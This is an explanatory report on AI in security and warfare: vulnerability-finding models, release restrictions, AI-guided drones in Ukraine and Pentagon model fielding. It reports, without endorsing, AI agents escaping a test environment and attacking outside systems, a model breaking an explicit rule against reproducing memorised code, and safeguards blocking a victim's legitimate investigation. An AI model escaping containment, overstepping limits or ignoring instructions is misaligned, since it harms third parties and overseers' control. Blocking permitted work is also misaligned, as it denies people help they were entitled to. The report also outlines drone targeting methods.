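Memorisation may also inflate some scores. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can find the planted flaw by comparison, which it can't do with code it has never seen. Proprietary models also draw on memorised code, so memorisation doesn't necessarily distort the gap between them and GLM-5.3. But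 it makes scores on open-source code a poor guide to performance against a military's private software.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic publishes counts for each stage from candidate to released fix. A candidate is a possible software flaw that a model has flagged. Outside reviewers check some of the candidates, and Anthropic reports the real flaws to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) with counts by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. The August column shows the counts just before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

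| Stage | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Flaws that reviewers had confirmed | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Flaws with maintainers, awaiting a fix | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) calculated that 202 fixes came to 0.8% of all the candidate flaws the models had found. That comparison is harsh, because nobody had yet checked most of the candidates. The fixes came to 4.4% of the confirmed flaws.

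In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published in November, Garrity pointed out that Anthropic had recorded only fifteen more fixes since the previous update while adding nearly 12,000 candidates. He also objected to Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of checked candidates are real, given that the register listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. The percentage and the register's counts can both be correct because, as EconoTimes explains, Anthropic counts a duplicate as a real flaw, and the percentage covers only candidates that outsiders have reviewed. However, finding a flaw that somebody else has already reported adds nothing to security.

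The figure of 217 almost certainly understates the number of repairs, because Anthropic updates its register rarely and in large batches. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic's work, about twice the number marked as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. These counts may also miss what Glasswing partners repaired in their own private code, which could be a large part of the benefit. Even with 629 fixes, about seven in eight of the reported open-source flaws still had no confirmed repair almost eight months after the programme began.

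### Why repair was the limit

The models found possible flaws much faster than people could review them. Over the 68 days between the two dates in the table, the models found about 174 candidates a day and people reviewed about 20 a day. On 2 November, 31,590 candidates were still unreviewed. At 20 a day, reviewing them would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new. In October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

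Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports directly to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, looked into 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 described no security flaw and six described real but minor ones. Because these reports had skipped human review, the result doesn't contradict the 94.2% figure, but it shows how much of a maintainer's time unreviewed reports can take.

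A maintainer who accepts a report has to reproduce the problem, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. AI models can help with all of this, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix, even though the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. After the release, users still have to install the new version. Earlier research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that in large organisations, a fix for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. A fix released on the first day of Project Glasswing might therefore not have reached that share of machines by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

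This last delay has become more dangerous. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong with the old version, and AI models make that quicker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Restricting the strongest model does little to protect users here, since attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

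An organisation that controls its own software can fix it faster because it doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The severity of those issues isn't known, so the number can't be compared directly with the open-source figures.

In response, Anthropic changed its rules on 16 November. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes the details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company explained that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays secret for months. An older estimate cited by Lbath and colleagues put the chance that somebody else finds a given secret flaw at about 5.7% a year, or 1.4% over 90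 days. Anthropic has given no new rate. It admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

Shorter deadlines push maintainers to act, but more flaws will also become public without a fix. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly attackers are finding the same flaws, and nobody has published that rate.

### The dispute over restricted release

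Anthropic argues that restricting Claude Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders a head start. They had about twenty weeks before a comparable model was available for download, and they found thousands of flaws in that time. It is hard to tell whether this prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But timely fixes by defenders could also explain the low number, and the data might not include flaws that an intelligence service exploited quietly.

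Restriction also kept the model from most defenders. Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have such tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Anthropic has moved some way towards this view. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and set up three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The repair figures weaken the argument for wider access somewhat, because many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. The argument is stronger for organisations that had no one scanning on their behalf.

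Restrictions can also make models refuse to help defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with the help of an AI model, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. Axios reported that they used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating an attack involves the same code and questions as carrying one out, so a strict filter can block victims as well as attackers.

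Some critics thought the restriction was pointless even before GLM-5.3 existed. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that ordinary hacking no longer required a frontier model. He cited a low-skilled hacker who had used two models from late 2025 to break into at least 14 companies. By June, Uren argued, the hacker could have done the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren concluded that governments should focus on securing systems and give up on keeping dangerous models from bad actors.

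He was right about routine attacks but premature about the skill that set Mythos Preview apart. A month later, even Kimi K3 could not take full control of a target in ExploitBench. The restriction therefore still offered some protection in July, but little from the end of August.

Other American companies also limited the value of restricting the model. By late June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and researchers could already find many of the same flaws with cheaper tools. A developer that restricts its own model doesn't control its competitors' models or the methods that make weaker models more useful.

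### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai also restricted its release, but only briefly. It warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, which included filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

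Z.ai presented publication as a service to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for free and said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The delay allowed time for testing but not for many repairs, since even Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws is twice as long. Irregular tested the officially released weights and found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks, which suggests that the delay did little for safety either.

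OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes in favour of open models, took this as a reason not to ban them. Later that month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software led him to reconsider, and he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. The wave shows that more flaws are being found, but not that GLM-5.3 found them or that open weights were the cause.

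### What military and intelligence users gained

Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview delayed a foreign cyber unit's access to this level of exploit-building by about twenty weeks. After that, the unit could download GLM-5.3, which builds exploits nearly as well, and run it on its own network. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fit on ten 80-gigabyte chips. Many more units could obtain ten chips than the 64 or more recommended for Kimi K3.

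China's own services may have had access to GLM-5.3 before the public could download it. The two-week delay applied to the public, and Z.ai chose which partners could work with the model earlier. The PLA-linked visits to Z.ai that the US House committees reported continued into August 2026, but no public evidence connects them with GLM-5.3 or shows that the PLA uses it.

A military user would also need to know whether the model follows orders. When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. An operator who wants access to one network without disturbing the one next to it can't rely on a model that breaks explicit rules to finish a task. Irregular advises organisations to test for this behaviour before giving the model more autonomy, and for a careful military that testing would add to the fielding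 delay.

Intelligence services keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them later, but a flaw loses its value when the maintainer fixes it. If AI models keep finding the same flaws independently, these secret collections will lose value faster on all sides. A service would then have a reason to use a flaw soon after finding it, and would depend more on a steady supply of new ones.

The best-documented government access to Mythos-class models is for testing. CAISI included Mythos Preview in its first run of ExploitBench. For the July assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested leading American proprietary models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Evaluators in two governments have therefore worked with more capable versions than ordinary customers can use, because the public versions keep those safeguards on. This doesn't show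 that a cyber command or an intelligence agency uses such models in operations, though an agency that did would have good reason to keep it secret.

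## AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Drones are better evidence of how fast a capability spreads than software on closed networks, because each side can take apart the other's wreckage. Russian forces began using attack drones with machine vision in mid to late 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). That put Ukraine three to nine months behind. The drones' guidance runs on small image-recognition networks that developers on both sides can build from published models, so the gap between American and Chinese frontier models hardly affects it.

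### How machine vision guides a drone

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching its camera feed. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why this often fails. Portable jammers block the signal within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, and hills or buildings can also cut it off. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

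With terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone takes over for the final approach. In a system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch to lock on. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while a neural network keeps refining its outline, and another algorithm flies the drone towards it. The drone needs no radio link after lock-on, so a jammer beside the target has no effect if the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range.

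The distance at which that is possible depends on the camera. A target of length L at distance d covers about

n = L·W / (2·d·tan(α/2))

pixels, where W is the width of the image in pixels and α is the camera's angle of view. With a 640-pixel image and a 90-degree view, a seven-metre tank covers 22 pixels at 100 metres but fewer than 5 at 500 metres, which is too few to recognise it. A 1,280-pixel camera with a 20-degree view gives 25 pixels at a full kilometre, but the pilot then sees a much narrower strip of ground. Differences in cameras may explain some conflicting claims about range. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software recognises targets from an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on small drones can't recognise targets 500 metres away.

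Machine vision can also replace satellite navigation, which both sides jam. Engineers load pictures of the terrain onto the drone's computer before launch, and in flight the software works out the drone's position by matching the camera's view to these pictures. American Tomahawk missiles navigated this way in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones now use the method to cross a 60-kilometre-wide belt of jamming along the Russian border.

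The most autonomous drones also select the target. An object-detection network draws boxes around the objects it finds in each camera frame and gives each one a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. The drone can then attack an object if its label is on a list of targets and its score is high enough. Raising the required score reduces attacks on the wrong objects but makes the drone miss more real targets.

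### Commercial parts

Almost everything AI guidance requires is available on the civilian market. The Fourth Law's module, with a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100 and fits the most common small drones. More demanding systems use Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that can process video and run neural networks on board. Ukrainian developers often start from published vision models and use limited sets of examples to train small networks that run on cheap chips. The company ZIR, for instance, trained its recognition software on public data and combines it with ArduPilot, a free autopilot program.

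Russia depends on the same market, despite sanctions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* analysed a Ukrainian database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and identified 705 drone components that could support AI. American companies made about 57% of the 465 processors, 69% of the 122 memory units and 38% of the 118 sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total, although China is now the main route for restricted chips into Russia. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so it is better evidence of where Russia's electronics come from than of how many Russian drones use AI.

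### Terminal guidance on small drones

Russia introduced machine vision to the war with the Lancet-3, a drone that circles an area before diving at a target, but the technology was unreliable at first. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. Ukrainian specialists who watched a later Lancet strike on a naval drone told CSIS that a human had probably steered the final approach. If the early Lancets also relied heavily on their operators, Russia's lead was shorter than it appears from the dates.

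In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the country would soon have an equivalent of the Lancet-3. The demonstration came a month later. Ukraine probably didn't copy the Lancet's software, because both countries had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023.

Russia then put terminal guidance on a much cheaper aircraft. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya, a small foam and plywood plane that appeared at the front in May 2024, and the state later financed mass production. It cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Every mass-produced version now has basic guidance, which follows a moving, high-contrast patch of the image without identifying the object. In September 2025, about two years after the Lancet-3 first used machine vision, Russian forces reportedly launched 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

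### AI-equipped Shaheds

The Shahed-136 is a larger Iranian attack drone, which Russia also builds under the name Geran-2. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) reports that a Ukrainian electronics expert published photographs on 19 June 2025 of the first one found with a machine-vision module. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Shahed shot down near Sumy that month and found a Jetson Orin computer and an infrared camera. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* adds that the drone appeared to have been made in Iran, with changes that Russia and Iran may have made together. The computer and camera show that the drone could process video, but not that it could choose a target unaided.

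Navigation by stored images took longer to reach Russia's Geran drones. Some Ukrainian long-range drones used it by March 2025. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported the same feature on Gerans in October 2026, nineteen months later. Russia could have added it sooner, since its smaller V2U drone already used the technique by June 2025.

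### The V2U

Ukrainian military intelligence described Russia's V2U drone on 9 June 2025, when Russian forces were already using it near Sumy. The agency said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and flies at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. It carried a modem for the mobile network and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module on a Chinese circuit board. United24 Media reported that an operator could take control through a Ukrainian SIM card.

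The drone reportedly ran YOLOv5, an object-detection model that the company Ultralytics published in 2020. If so, Russia built its most autonomous known drone around a free model that was about five years old.

The V2U's parts alone don't show how autonomous it was, because, as Calibre Defence cautioned, that depended on how well its developers had trained the models. Wreckage found later in the war is stronger evidence. The V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have been steering them. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Removing the modem defeats jamming, but it also stops the drone from sending back pictures, so its developers learn less from each flight.

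There is less evidence that the drones cooperate. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian expert observed a group of six with wings of different colours. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. CSIS suggests that the colours help the drones tell one another apart on camera, but describes this as an inference.

On 26 May, eight days after that sighting, a Ukrainian start-up reported the first combat trials of a "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Fedorov said the system could find and strike targets by itself. Ukraine could not have copied the Russian drones in eight days, so the two countries evidently developed the capability in parallel.

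### Autonomous weapons in 2026

By mid-2026 Russia was also testing autonomous targeting on the cheap Molniya drone. On 6 July one of these drones killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to a *New York Times* account cited in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted. Ukraine could therefore study what the software was designed to look for.

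The same family of computers also appeared in larger weapons. In August, *War&Sanctions* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) reported a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile, but said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. By late November, Ukrainian sources had identified these computers in several types of Russian drones and missiles (Militarnyi, 2026, *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles*). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warns that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

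### Hit rates and numbers

Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that autonomous guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. On average, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit at 15% and one or two at 75%. The figures come from interviews rather than mission records, and some of the people interviewed sell the systems. Units may also have used guided drones against easier targets. Highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, so they gain much less from it than beginners do.

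Other accounts are less favourable. A manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that it was still "raw" and had trouble following moving targets. It usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but pilots struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to lock on. Decoys, camouflage, fog and snow also cause errors. Russia had placed jammers along the front line as well as around targets, so a drone could lose contact soon after launch, before the target was in view and terminal guidance could help. Both armies therefore turned to drones steered through a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect.

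Few Ukrainian drones had AI guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the true total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. No public count shows how many Ukraine actually bought. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Russia's Molniya launches that September suggest that the simplest kind of guidance became common soon afterwards.

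### How long an advantage lasts

CSIS states that an adversary can copy drone hardware "within weeks", but that encryption makes software slower to copy. It gives no cases or dates to support the estimate of weeks. The changes that can be dated from public reports took longer.

| Change | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine matches the Lancet-3's machine vision | mid to late 2023 | demonstration in March 2024 | 3 to 9 months |
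| Russia takes its Tyuvik guided drone from first tests to serial production | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months |
| Ukraine tries to match Russia's output of fibre-optic drones | mid-2024 | still behind in June 2025 | about a year or more |
| Russia removes the V2U's modem | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | 3 to 5 months |

Armies have guided weapons by wire for decades, and fibre-optic drones need no advanced software. Yet Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production after about a year. An engineer may well be able to copy a captured drone in weeks, but the copy won't make much difference until the army also has factories, components and trained crews.

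Updating software can be faster. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone to retrain its model. Its engineers then update all the sensors remotely. But a detected drone still has to be stopped. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 uses its speed and altitude to evade Ukraine's cheap interceptors, and that countering it may require a new aircraft. Tom's Hardware reported a Ukrainian general's complaint that procurement rounds were also slowing the response to new Shaheds.

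The dates in the table are rough because they record when each technology became public, not when each side first had it. They suggest that a new feature gives an advantage for several months, and sometimes for a year or more if the rival has to build up mass production. An estimate of weeks fits the time a rival needs to copy a prototype or retrain a recognition model better than the time it needs to bring a capability into general use.

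### Battlefield data

Recognition models need examples of real targets as a drone's camera shows them, including vehicles under nets, in bad weather or trying to escape. Ukraine has collected far more of this material than most countries could. On 12 March 2026 it offered allies access to its combat data for training drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). In June, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reported that the archive contained more than two million hours of drone footage and was growing by over five terabytes a day.

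Partners can train models on the footage but can't take it away. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that this gives partners a reason to keep cooperating with Ukraine, since they would otherwise lose access to new material. Russia also gathers combat footage, but in mid-2025 it was still trying to build a shared system like Ukraine's Delta, which combines and analyses data from many units.

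This advantage needs constant renewal, because data loses value when the fighting changes. In 2022 a Ukrainian team trained models on roadside cameras to track Russian convoys. When Russian forces retreated from the north, the convoys largely disappeared and the models became much less useful, so the team had to start again with drone footage. Ukraine's archive would probably also be less useful in a war fought mainly at sea.

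### What combat changes

Combat reveals weaknesses in drones designed to peacetime requirements. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. Russian jamming defeated it in Ukraine. Skydio's teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a drone that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

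Engineers can also learn from captured equipment what they have to counter. By January 2026, Ukraine's public database listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons. Anyone who recovers an unencrypted drone may get its software too, which is why some Ukrainian systems require a PIN code before each mission.

Both sides finish much of their testing in combat. This saves time but exposes soldiers and civilians to failures that a longer trial might have caught. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia occurred during what appears to have been a combat test. Small suppliers also speed up adoption, because they can try a design at the front before the state pays for mass production. By contrast, Kronshtadt, an established Russian manufacturer that relied on state contracts, promoted drone swarms from 2021, but there is no public evidence that it ever fielded one.

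A military at peace can hire small suppliers, shorten its tests if its government accepts the risk, and buy from companies with combat experience. In March 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall won the first phase of an American drone competition. But a military at peace lacks an enemy who responds to each new system, captured examples of that enemy's latest equipment, and a steady supply of new combat data. Allies can share some of the equipment and data, but only from their own wars. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and their drone research is known mainly from papers, patents and tenders.

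## The Pentagon's rule of fielding new models within 30 days

Russia and Ukraine adopt new drone technology quickly because their forces need it at the front. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sought similar speed by ordering officials on 9 January 2026 to arrange for the latest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. But a new version of Google's Gemini took about eight weeks to become generally available to the defence department's staff, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had not arrived after 53 days.

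### Hegseth's order

Hegseth issued the rule in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He therefore ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads its AI programmes, to agree a delivery schedule with developers that would make it possible to field new models within 30 days. The order does not require each model to be fielded within that time, and it names no penalty for missing the target. However, Hegseth also made delivery at this speed a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a slow developer could lose a contract to a faster one with a weaker model.

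Several other orders support the rule. The AI office has to measure how quickly seven priority projects deploy their systems and report the results to senior officials every month. A new "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, including the department's own testing rules. Hegseth wanted obstacles removed in areas including security authorisation, testing, certification and contracting.

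Hegseth also required new AI systems to be modular. Each part must connect to the others through documented interfaces, so that another company can replace the model without help from the main contractor. Without such interfaces, a system built around one model might need months of redesign before it could use the next.

Hegseth justified the policy by describing military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He said the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of "imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either. In AI research, alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned model might ignore an instruction, or finish a task in a way its user would have forbidden.

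### GenAI.mil and its models

The rule is easiest to test on GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million military, civilian and contract personnel access to commercial models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The site offered only Google's models for almost nine months. Staff may use them with sensitive but unclassified information (Impact Level 5 in the department's cloud security standard).

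Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available on GenAI.mil in late April 2026. Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public-sector business, said military users got it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Eight weeks is nearly twice the 30-day limit. But users had already worked with a preview for several weeks, so the delay may have been close to 30 days if the preview counts as deployment, a term Hegseth's memorandum doesn't define.

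ChatGPT took much longer to field. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February without a launch date. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the first specific launch date, early July, in mid-June. The service, called ChatGPT Mil, opened on 31 August, about eight weeks after that date and 203 days after the announcement. The Department of War traced the project to a partnership with OpenAI that began in 2025.

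Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's xAI, opened on the same day. The department had signed an agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025 and planned to deploy Grok in "early 2026", according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Grok launched 252 days after the agreement, which was five months late if "early 2026" meant by the end of March. The Department of War announced the launch in August, although Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) had described Grok in February as live since 22 December, the date of the agreement.

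| Model or service | Starting point | Available on GenAI.mil | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | public release, February 2026 | late April 2026 | about 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | public release, March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | public release, 9 July 2026 | not yet on 31 August | more than 53 days |
| ChatGPT as a service | announcement, 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
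| Grok as a service | agreement, 22 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 252 days |

The last two rows measure how long the department took to add a new supplier, so they don't strictly test the rule. But a new supplier's models can also be old. ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work said GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July, so the service started two versions behind.

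GPT-5.6 Terra is also less powerful than another version, Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), which describes Sol as the most powerful version and Terra as a balance between power and speed. OpenAI staggered the release at the US government's request before opening it broadly on 9 July. Counting from that date leaves out the earlier stage and makes the delay look shorter.

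Other government customers also had to wait. Terra reached Amazon's cloud for US government work on 24 August, 46 days after its broad release, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon also offered the faster Luna there, but its announcement did not include Sol.

### What a shorter delay would change

If a developer releases a model every T days and each takes d days to reach the military, military users have the developer's newest model for a fraction

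1 − d/T

of the time, provided that d is less than T. OpenAI's releases between March and July were about 60 days apart. At that rate, a delay of 30 days would give military users the newest model half the time. A delay of eight weeks would give it to them only 7% of the time, about four days in every sixty.

The loss of quality is smaller than those percentages suggest. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a model falls roughly 1 point behind the frontier in 30 days, 2 points in eight weeks, and 6 or 7 points in five or six months. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April, it was about 8 points ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6.

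A long fielding delay can therefore use up most of a lead in models. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on one composite index, and anyone could download it eleven weeks before ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4. American staff had Gemini 3.1 Pro in the meantime, so they weren't limited to a model that only matched the Chinese one. The delay would have left them more exposed if the department had depended on OpenAI alone.

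### Authorisation and security testing

Before a department can use a new computer system, an official has to grant an authorisation to operate, formally accepting the system's security risks. The official needs evidence about where the data goes, who can see it and how an attacker might get in. Hegseth ordered faster "reciprocity", in which one part of the Pentagon accepts an authorisation that another has granted instead of repeating the work.

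In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official calls preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. Its staff have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate the requests it will receive. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into the environment or the model could get out. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed that this second danger is real.

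OpenAI and the department started building the military version of ChatGPT in February. It had to run separately from the commercial product, because a commercial service can't hold controlled military information. OpenAI also promised not to train its public models on data from GenAI.mil. None of this work depends much on the model version, so the next version should arrive faster. The eight weeks Gemini took, on a platform where Google was already established, are probably a better guide to normal updates than the 203 days ChatGPT took.

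Infrastructure also affects how quickly a company can field a new model. Dahut argued that Google can get new software accredited faster because it uses software to separate government customers within its commercial cloud, whereas competitors use physically separate data centres. She was promoting her own company, but the reasoning is sound, because a developer that maintains one system has less to rebuild and recheck for each release than one that maintains two. The 30-day criterion therefore favours companies that own accredited cloud infrastructure, and those companies don't necessarily have the best models.

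Fielding a model on classified networks is harder still. Breaking Defense called approval for secret and top-secret data a "much higher hurdle". A proprietary model must also run inside the closed network, so its developer has to trust the government with the weights, the developer's most valuable file.

Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to offer models at all classification levels. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, to deploy AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data (the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that a senior official in the AI office described plans that month to extend GenAI.mil to those levels. Like a procurement notice, the agreements show what the department intends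 to use. ChatGPT and Grok opened in August with approval only for Level 5.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Contract terms can delay a model longer than any test. In mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the department. When GenAI.mil opened, officials expected to add Anthropic's Claude. A month later Hegseth ordered contract officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract within 180 days, and wrote that the department must use models free from company policies that could limit lawful military applications.

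The Pentagon demanded the right to use any product it bought for any purpose it considered lawful. Anthropic refused, insisting on contractual limits that would keep Claude out of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Around late February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems.

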